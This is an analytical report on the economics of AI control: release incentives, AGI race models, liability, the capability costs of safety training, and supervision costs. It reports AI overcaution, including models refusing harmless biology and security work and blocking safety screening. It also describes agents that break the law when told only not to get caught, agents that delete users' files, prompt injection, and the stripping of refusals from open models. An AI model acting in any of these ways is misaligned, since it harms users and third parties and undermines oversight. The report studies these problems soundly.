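A developer could gain by loosening control over an AI it owns but lose by releasing it. Suppose the AI brings in $100 a day when it waits for approval at each step and costs $40 to run, leaving the developer $60. Without approvals, it brings in $130 and leaves $90. As a free agent, it would choose more valuable work and bring in $180, pay its own running costs and give the developer 15% of its revenue, or $27. Release would raise output by $50 a day compared with loosening, but the developer would be $63 a day worse off. The developer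 would need half of the AI's revenue to match the $90 it made from loosening.

Salib proposes that a freed AI could instead repay the cost of creating it, plus a capped profit. He notes that a high cap on returns did not stop people from investing in OpenAI. Filan thinks a cap would also be better than a permanent share of revenue, which would act as a tax on everything the AI sold. A generous cap might preserve the incentive to build new systems, but a company that already owned a profitable AI would still usually earn more by keeping it.

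Salib and Goldstein argue that faster growth would eventually make up for what humans gave up. If free AI systems consumed half of all resources, people would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been otherwise. If freedom raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, reaching that point would take about 36 years. A company that freed its AI would bear the loss immediately but share the later gain with everyone, including its competitors.

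Releasing an AI could benefit its developer by reducing the developer's liability. Salib thinks that much of the liability for a free AI's actions should fall on the AI, since the developer would no longer control it. But a newly freed AI might have no money to pay for the harm it caused. A company with a dangerous system could then profit by giving up ownership and leaving the public with the risk. To prevent this, the law could hold developers responsible for careless training or require insurance.

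Without such an advantage, a developer that freed its AI could be undercut by rivals that still owned theirs and didn't have to share the proceeds with them. Sugar planters in the British colonies faced similar competition after emancipation from slave-grown Cuban sugar. The planters had not chosen to free their workers, and an AI company probably would not choose to free its AI unless the law required all of its competitors to free theirs too.

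## Models of competition between AI developers and users

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent for tasks that are worth $100 each and cost $70 to run. Tight control, such as frequent stops for approval, cuts the agent's output by 20%. Loosening control restores that output but adds 6 in 10,000 to the chance of a $50,000 accident, which is an expected harm of $30 per task. The firm bears half of this harm and outsiders bear the rest. Counting only this extra harm, each task yields:

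| | Tight control | Loose control |
|---|---|---|
| Value of output | $80 | $100 |
| Running cost | $70 | $70 |
| Extra harm to the firm | $0 | $15 |
| **Firm's profit** | **$10** | **$15** |
| Extra harm to outsiders | $0 | $15 |
| **Gain to society** | **$10** | **$0** |

The firm gains $5 by loosening control, while society loses $10. Hornbeck and Logan's formula for emancipation, c − r, has the same structure because most of the cost in that case also fell on people other than the decision-maker.

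When a task is worth $100, a cautious owner can keep tight control and still make a profit, so rivals have not yet forced the firm to loosen it. If competition lowers the value of a task to $85, a firm with loose control breaks even, while a firm with tight control produces $68 of output and loses $2.

Let f be the share of the harm that the firm bears. At the original price, loosening control gains the firm $20 of output and costs it $30 × f, so it keeps control if f is more than two thirds.

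Lower prices weaken the temptation to loosen control, because the output lost to control is worth less. At a price of $85, that output is worth $17, and the firm prefers control if it bears more than 57% of the harm. But the outcome in a crowded market depends on which kind of firm can survive at the lower price. A firm with tight control needs $87.50 to break even ($70 divided by 0.8), while a firm with loose control needs $70 + $30 × f, where f is the share of the harm it bears. The loose firm can undercut the tight one only if f is below about 58%.

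Competition can favor control. If firms bore 60% of the harm, a firm with no rivals and a price of $100 would loosen control, because it would earn $12 instead of $10. In a market with many competitors, a firm that loosened control would have to charge $88 to break even, and it would lose its customers to firms that kept control and charged $87.50.

The $70 running cost includes what the firm pays the AI's developer. A developer with a large enough profit margin could charge a little less to keep firms that control their AI systems in business, much as falling slave prices would have protected slave farms from competition. Competition would then reduce the developer's profit before it led firms to give up control.

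### Races to build the first system

Companies that use AI compete partly on price, but companies that build it may compete to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a winner-takes-all race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

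A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra ε risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

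se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skipping precautions.

The other two cases are that each team knows only its own capability, or that all teams know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

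| Teams | Enmity | No one knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in every row here, but not when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

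The risk of disaster also rises when rivals are closer in capability. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.8 chooses 80% safety and a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses 10%. The second team doesn't try to win because it could do so only by dropping its own safety to zero, which would guarantee a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and making agreements that hold every team to more safety than it would choose alone.

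This race model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which is the first step of the claim about control, and derives the consequences. "Safety" in the model is also broader than limits on a running agent, since it could include testing or alignment research.

### How hard a capable system is to make safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the conflict between safety and performance vary. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ):

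p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the returns to computing power diminish. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance.

The key parameter, θ, sets the size of what Jensen and colleagues call the safety tax. When θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. When it is zero or negative, performance and safety go together. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless the cars were both capable and safe.

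The value of θ determines whether more expensive chips would make AI safer. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%, because the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety lowers it. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 41%. Raising the price of computing power for every developer therefore helps only when θ is greater than α/β.

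The value of θ also determines whether close rivals are dangerous. When θ is high, helping the weaker developer catch up leads both to cut corners on safety, as in Armstrong's race. When θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, and a wide gap can be worse because the developer that is behind cuts corners to stay competitive.

Subsidizing the developer that fears a disaster more can also backfire, because it may push the rival to take more risks. In many cases, subsidizing the less cautious developer improved safety more, because that developer could then afford to slow down. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, mostly with two developers, and did not prove that they hold in general.

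### More rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by the political economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same industry resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote more of them to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

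Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and a catastrophe costs every firm 200, whether or not it took part. With five firms racing, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, so even the winner can expect to lose 20. A firm that joins the race expects

0.2 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −68

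If it stays out of the race and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 38%, its expected payoff is −76. It therefore joins, though it would prefer that nobody raced.

In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. An article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), which employs two of the three researchers behind the model, explains that when there are few firms, giving each more to spend can let it invest in safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power could then do harm. Racing firms in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common rules would free them from having to keep up.

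Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing. A developer bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and it can take a prize from its rivals by arriving early. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If N developers decided together, they would accept another month whenever V is at least r, the monthly discount rate. A developer deciding alone accepts it only if

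V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first term is N times r because each developer counts only 1/N of the hazard. In the second term, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 50%, the racing developer demands a reduction of about 8.3% for each month of delay, 33 times what the group would demand.

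In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers racing and 81% with four or five. Each new developer brings its own computing power, unlike in the Chicago model.

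These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing developers use half their computing power for research. The model can therefore show how strong the contest must be if developers race that fast, but not whether they do. It also assumes that safety research makes good progress during a delay. Otherwise, waiting would only prolong the danger, and developers would not slow down even if they acted together.

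### When rivals hold back

Rivalry does not always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause development at any time while watching each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. Once the leading AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

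The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, there is one equilibrium in which they race and another in which they keep pace with safety.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety. But if one expects the other to race regardless, its best response is to race too, because slowing down would give up its lead.

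Firms are therefore most likely to show restraint without a rule when the danger to themselves is large. An agent that might leak a customer database does not threaten to destroy the whole industry, so mutual restraint does little to stop firms from loosening ordinary controls.

To sustain restraint, firms also have to see what their rivals are doing. If each can hide new capabilities for a time L, a firm that breaks the arrangement gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond. With g = 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead is equivalent to three months of development at full speed. For intermediate levels of danger, firms cannot sustain restraint if the delay is long enough.

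Armstrong's race model supports the opposite advice, since knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. Its teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's moves, and a firm that slows down can be rewarded by its rival slowing down too. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to the situation of AI developers, who release many models and constantly react to each other.

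The companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that stopping is permanent and that a firm may fear its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can make things worse, because somewhat faster detection tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Stopping immediately makes sense again only when detection is fast enough.

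### Selection among firms and agents

The race models assume that developers choose their actions strategically. Hendrycks argues that competition would have a similar effect through natural selection even if most developers didn't. Natural selection requires variation, copying and differences in success, and he expects AI agents to meet all three conditions. He predicts that companies will give their agents different goals and limits and copy the designs that do well, and that new generations could appear within minutes.

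In his main example, one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so he expects it to generally do better and spread, even if no one wants lawless agents.

The value of those extra options depends on enforcement. Suppose an illegal deal would earn $10,000, with a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine. The less scrupulous agent gains $5,000 on average by taking it. If the fine were $200,000, a competent agent would decline, and the two agents would do equally well. An agent that underestimated its chance of being caught would do worse than the one that never breaks the law.

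An agent can also lose business by having more options, because customers may prefer to deal with an agent that cannot cheat them. Similarly, a Cuban slave worked harder once his owner could no longer raise the price of his freedom.

Owners also decide which agents to copy, and an owner will drop an agent that steals from the company if the theft comes to light. Selection by owners therefore favors agents whose harms go unnoticed by their owners or fall on others, rather than selfish agents in general. Hendrycks proposes several counterforces, including regulation, limits on what agents can do, and careful design of their motives.

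Kulveit and colleagues argue that such counterforces could weaken as AI spreads. They say economies serve people largely because they depend on people's work and spending. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers earn their money by working. If AI did most of the work, people would have less money with which to reward careful companies. Companies that had grown rich from AI could use their wealth to influence the law. Firms that expected to automate a job would also stop training people to do it, leaving fewer people able to check the AI's work.

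This argument is stronger than the prediction that controlled firms will lose customers, because it explains why the usual remedies might fail, but it is also harder to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because if the loss of human influence damaged the companies and governments that pay for AI, progress might slow and the pressure might ease.

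Neither selection argument includes a rate of selection. In the example at the start of this section, selection would eliminate the firms with tight control if firms bore 50% of the harm, but would eliminate the firms with loose control if firms bore 60%. The argument that competition selects the more profitable arrangement is sound, but it does not establish whether tight or loose control is more profitable.

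### Liability and insurance

In the worked example, the firm would keep control at any price up to $100 if a liability rule raised its share of the harm from half to more than two thirds. The law would not need to specify how to control the agent, so a firm could use a cheaper way to prevent the accident if it found one.

But a firm can't pay more than it has. If it owns only $20,000, the $50,000 accident costs it at most $20,000. Even if the law makes it liable for all the damage, its expected loss is $12 per task, less than the $20 of output it gains by loosening control. Full liability would change its decision only if it had more than about $33,000 in assets. Liability therefore works best on large companies and may give small, poorly funded ones an advantage.

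The difficulty of proving what caused an accident also limits liability. If victims can trace only half of the accidents to the AI that caused them, a firm that pays full damages in every case it loses still pays for only half of the harm. Courts could correct for this by awarding double damages.

Compulsory insurance would solve the problem of small firms if the insurer can see how the firm controls its AI. An insurer that can inspect the controls would charge $30 more for each task done without them, and the firm would keep them. But if the insurer can't tell which firms keep their controls, it has to charge every firm the same premium. The firm would then gain the full $20 by loosening control, compared with $5 when it had no insurance and bore half of the harm.

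Liability and insurance don't work for a disaster that destroys the company, the insurer and the court. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that lose all their profits in a disaster but ignore the harm to everyone else. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took some of that harm into account. To make firms do so for a catastrophe, a government would have to charge them for the risk in advance, because nobody could collect afterward.

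### Common rules

A rule that binds every firm removes the competitive disadvantage of tight control. If all firms in the example had to keep tight control, competition would lower the price only to $87.50. Customers would pay $2.50 more than the $85 charged by firms with loose control, and expected harm to outsiders would fall by $15 for each task's worth of output.

One firm slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. When one of Gan's three developers adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They find that one firm's credible commitment to go slower can lead competitors to slow down and may benefit every firm in the race. Competitors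 also slow down in Gan's model, but the results suggest that the effect is limited.

A rule has to cover whatever causes the danger. Gan also considers a rule that makes every developer devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, but does not limit speed. Developers respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Rules on how companies supervise their agents could have a similar weakness if companies responded by giving the agents more dangerous work.

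A common rule might also be a tax or subsidy. Jensen and colleagues describe earlier work that found that taxing unsafe development and subsidizing safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can suppress useful innovation. That work assumed a single government and no foreign competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country but is much harder to apply between countries.

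A rule that all developers go slowly needs enforcement because any one of them could still improve its chance of winning by secretly speeding up. Testing AI systems for danger does not solve this problem unless someone can act on the results. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such tests lose much of their value when competition prevents a developer from stopping.

Gan finds that if developers published every discovery immediately, they would have no incentive to race, even with no limit on speed. No developer could get ahead of the others, and each would bear the full hazard that its own research added. But developers could keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read the research that developers did publish.

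### Customers and large leads

Even without a law, customers can give firms a reason to keep a control if the harm falls on them and they can see it coming. Suppose the $15 of harm that the firm doesn't bear in the worked example falls on its customers instead of strangers. A customer who knew this would pay $100 for work done under tight control but only $85 for the same amount done under loose control. The firm would then earn nothing by loosening control and $10 by keeping it. If customers couldn't tell which firms kept their controls, both kinds of work would sell for the same price and the advantage of keeping control would disappear.

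Pressure from customers does not protect people who aren't customers, and it may not protect customers themselves when the harm is gradual. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that healthy competition did not stop the spread of recommendation algorithms and addictive content. Customers will probably push harder for controls that prevent visible mistakes, such as a deleted database, than for controls against rare or delayed harms.

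A large lead could also protect controls. In Armstrong's race model, a leader that is far enough ahead chooses complete safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a sufficiently large subsidy to one developer makes disaster as unlikely as one wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use its cheap computing power for safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, since it may speed up the race while rivals can still compete.

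In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader is willing to wait for its rival only if the leader has not gone too far beyond what safety research can handle. Past that point, waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still leave the leader exposed to the danger, so it keeps racing.

The result about subsidies also depends on the model's assumption that developers care only about winning a fixed prize, so a developer that is certain to win has no use for more performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not strictly hold if better performance is valuable in itself, as it is for a company that sells its AI's output.

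## What alignment training costs in capability

The race models take the cost of safety as given. Jensen and colleagues, for instance, show that a great deal depends on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe, but they do not estimate the difference. Researchers can measure part of this cost by testing the same AI model before and after alignment training. In some studies the model lost nearly all of its ability to do the tasks tested, and in others it improved slightly. Much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers trained the model.

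In 2022, OpenAI found that the training that made customers prefer InstructGPT also lowered its scores on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of the original training text reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. Anthropic reported the same year that after training to be helpful and harmless, its small models did worse on standard tests, while its larger models did as well as before or better.

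Both companies used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues (2024) with the first comprehensive study of what models forget during this training. They found that merging models, for example by averaging the parameters from before and after training, worked best to limit the forgetting, though a slight loss remained.

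### Losses in reasoning models

Safety training can reduce the capability of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training it to reason had made it much better at math and science, but much more likely to answer harmful questions.

They then trained it to refuse, using one of two sets, each with 1,000 harmful questions and example answers. In the SafeChain set, each answer follows a long discussion of why the request is a problem. In the DirectRefusal set, the reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests and the percentage of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

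| Version of the model | Contest math | Graduate science | General math | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model safe but left it worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. A model trained on a thousand examples of one-sentence reasoning, and no harmless questions, may well learn to reason less on every question. SafeChain lowered scores by 7 points on average and removed only half of the harmful answers. The contest has 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems.

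Two other reasoning models lost about 15 points on the science test after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, one of them lost 1 point, and the other lost 8 points with no reduction in its harmful answers. Nearly all of this is what Leike calls a performance tax, since each round of safety training took 15 minutes or less on eight processors.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the capability lost in safety training to a mismatch between the safety examples, which usually come from another model, and the way the trained model reasons. They had a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 restate each example in its own words, then trained it on the restated examples. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

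| Safety examples | Average after training on the originals | Average after training on the restated examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |

Restating the examples recovered more than half of the loss in two cases and kept the model about as safe, but a loss of 9 to 16 points remained. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, and that reasoning got worse as they added more of the original examples. Much of the damage in these experiments may therefore come from training that added little safety.

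### Training for safety and ability together

Huang and colleagues warn that their result might not hold for reinforcement learning, which they did not test. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, did test it, and trained models on harmful requests, harmless requests, math and coding at the same time. Their method also stops safety training from undoing what the model learns about reasoning. Let s be the change to the parameters that would most improve safety at a given step, and r the change that would most improve reasoning. If the dot product s·r is negative, the two changes conflict, and the method replaces s with

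s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) × r

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with s = (2, −1) and r = (0, 1). Then s·r is −1, and s′ is (2, 0). The new update keeps the part of the safety change that does not affect reasoning and drops the part that would work against it. This protects reasoning only approximately, because it assumes that each step is small.

A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 44% to 93% on the safety tests, while its average on five tests of math, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters also became much safer, and their averages on the five general tests rose slightly. Sun and colleagues' main results for a 671-billion-parameter model include only one general test, a broad exam called MMLU, on which the model's score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. With simpler forms of reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model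 lost 3 to 4 points.

These figures probably understate the loss, because the models also practiced math and coding during the safety training. A developer that spent the same effort on math and coding alone might have built a more capable model. Even so, the losses are far smaller than in Huang's experiments. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety tests, concludes that the evidence doesn't support assuming a loss is unavoidable.

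The same safety data can also reduce capability by very different amounts in different models, so a single figure for the alignment tax would mean little. Training on STAR-1 lowered the score of Xie's model by 17 points but lowered the score of Sun's model, which is the same size, by only 4, though the two teams used different tests.

### Losses in agents

An agent can fail in more ways than a model that answers one question, because an error at one step can ruin the rest of the task. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) studied training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. They gave agents 97 harmless office, banking and travel tasks and counted how many the agents finished within ten steps.

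An agent based on Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, finished 87% of the tasks without defensive training, 80% after one kind and 64% after a second kind. For an agent based on Mistral 7B, the figures were 51%, 14% and 1%. After the second kind of training, both agents refused to use their tools at the first step in nearly half of the tasks, before they had read anything that could contain an attack.

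Li and Zhao conclude that this kind of training systematically destroys competence. But an agent trained with Meta's own version of the more damaging method finished 86% of the tasks. The comparison with 87% is rough because Meta used a slightly newer model, but it suggests that careful training can avoid most of the loss.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training is the wrong tool for agents. A chatbot does harm through its words, and it can learn to recognize harmful ones. But whether deleting a file is harmful depends on whether the user authorized it, which an agent may not be able to tell from the text it sees. The paper recommends enforcing limits outside the model instead. Developers who did this would replace part of the alignment tax with a control tax.

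Caution can also make an agent less helpful without making it less competent. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models on simulated tasks such as freeing space on a full disk, where a careless agent might delete important files. Other models scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness. Whether Plaut trained for safety, helpfulness or both, the results fell close to a single line, with safer models being less helpful (R² = 0.77). None of the models learned to be both safe and helpful, although the training data included examples of behavior that was both, such as looking up the facts and then offering the user clear options.

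Plaut removed every reference to safety from the helpfulness score, so an agent could score highly by deleting the user's files to free up the disk. An owner who needed those files might prefer the agent with the lower score. In the terms used earlier, the score measures the output lost to caution (L) without subtracting the damage to the owner that caution prevents (D).

When Plaut trained the safe agents again, only for helpfulness, they kept 84% of their gain in safety. Developers can't count on safety lasting this well, though, because earlier studies of chatbots found that further training easily erodes refusals.

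The trade-off Plaut found may be a limit of the training method. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 groups of matched tasks and found none that reliably did authorized work while blocking hidden harm. But with an add-on meant to align their reasoning, agents completed more authorized work in all ten setups tested and blocked at least as much harm as before in eight.

### Refusing harmless requests

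A model can keep its full ability and still be less useful if it refuses reasonable requests. Sun and colleagues measured such refusals using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of these prompts before safety training and 48% afterward. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced the refusal rate to 22%.

Leading developers report much lower rates. Anthropic tested its current Claude models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages and without the filters it uses in its products. The models refused at most 0.6% of these requests through the API and 0.3% to 1.5% in the Claude app, where they receive standing safety instructions. For Claude Fable 5.1, those instructions raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5%. They also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to about 1 in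 300, an increase most businesses would hardly notice.

Refusal rates are far higher in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave two slightly older Claude models 12 harmless research prompts, five times each. Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. Two rival models, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1, refused less than 1% of a larger set that also included more sensitive prompts. However, the rates can change sharply with the framing of the prompts, as when Amazon's Nova Pro went from 0.6% to 87%.

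Sometimes the refusals obstruct safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) had models screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to look at 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 that stood in for toxins. Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused none.

Some of the gap between these results and Anthropic's own may come from filters rather than training. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one outside test to a weaker model. Whatever the cause, an average across many subjects would hide a loss concentrated in one of them. A model that refuses 1% of all sensitive requests may be almost useless to a biologist, who can switch to a rival that refuses nothing.

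### Whether alignment pays for itself

Some people in the AI industry think the benefits of alignment training usually outweigh any loss in capability, and customers' preference for InstructGPT supports this view. The training narrows a model's output to answers that people want. Buyers also pay for reliability, so a developer that makes its model more predictable may gain enough sales to outweigh lower test scores.

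OpenAI's latest results fit this view. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly released at the time, handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. In an internal test, 0.2% of prompt injections succeeded, down from 3.8%, which matters a great deal to a company that lets an agent read its email. But Astra differs from its predecessor in many ways, so the comparison does not rule out that Astra would have been more capable at other work without alignment training.

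The argument is convincing for training that makes a model do what its user wants. Customers would pay for a model that follows instructions, resists hijacking and doesn't delete the wrong files, so competition favors this training. Other training teaches a model to refuse tasks that some customers would pay for, such as attacking a competitor's website or deceiving consumers. The harm from these tasks falls mostly on outsiders, so the user has less reason to want the restriction.

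If alignment training is profitable overall, that is only weak evidence that developers would keep its prohibitions. Suppose training a model to follow instructions adds $200,000 a month to a developer's revenue, and training it to refuse certain jobs loses $30,000 a month in business. Together they add $170,000, but a rival that trains only for instruction-following gains $200,000. Refusals would still make commercial sense if they saved the developer more than $30,000 a month in lawsuits and lost reputation.

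This matters only if developers can separate the two parts. *EvalSafetyGap* describes studies that traced refusals in some models to a few localized components, which suggests that a developer could remove those components and leave the rest of the model largely intact. It adds that safety as a whole may be harder to separate.

People already alter open models to refuse less, and the results vary. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four official models with versions that others had altered in this way. Each version made 150 attempts at authorized security work, such as finding a planted flaw in a program.

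| Model | Official version | Less restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |

The altered version of the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, could not use the tools properly. Refusals do not explain the results for the larger Gemma model, because neither version visibly refused anything. The altered Gemma models also did better at ordinary coding, so the alterations may have affected more than their willingness to help. David and Gervais therefore don't attribute the gap to safety training. Their results are better evidence that removing restrictions can damage a model than that restrictions reduce its capability by a particular amount.

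### Why leading models may differ

Most of these experiments briefly train a small, finished model for safety, whereas leading developers work on safety throughout training. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for Astra ranged from choosing the initial training text to grading answers during reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the earliest of these stages by adding synthetic text about AI to a model's initial training data. This improved the model's alignment and only marginally affected its general abilities. The paper also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a method if it is simple and reduces performance only slightly, so the methods in commercial use may reduce performance less than the average published one.

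Reasoning and safety can also go together. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, started with models whose reasoning training had neglected safety, which left a lot to repair.

Outsiders can't easily measure how much capability a leading model loses to alignment training, because they would need to compare it with the same model without that training. Companies publish scores for the finished product. Low refusal rates and high test scores are compatible with either a small loss or a larger one hidden by other improvements.

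Prohibiting a type of work may sacrifice more as models improve, even if the loss in test scores shrinks. David and Gervais's small models succeeded in at most 14% of their attempts at security work, so forbidding it would have deprived their owners of little. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit, a program that uses a security flaw, in 245 of 250 much harder trials. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells more widely, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. When a model this capable refuses security work, it withholds something that both security teams and criminals would pay for.

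## What supervision and restrictions cost

Limits that work from outside a model leave its abilities intact, but they add overhead every time the agent runs. This control tax includes reviewers' time, waiting, computing power, harmless actions that checkers block, and tasks the agent can't do with restricted access. Human checking seems to be the most expensive part, and software companies have already begun to cut it.

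### Code review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. Because the developers took up AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare how each one's output changed after adoption with how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI increased the number of proposed changes per developer by about 50%. The raw number doubled, but only in the tenth month.

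Someone was supposed to check all of this. The total number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company closed the gap mostly by letting software do the reviewing:

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
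| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

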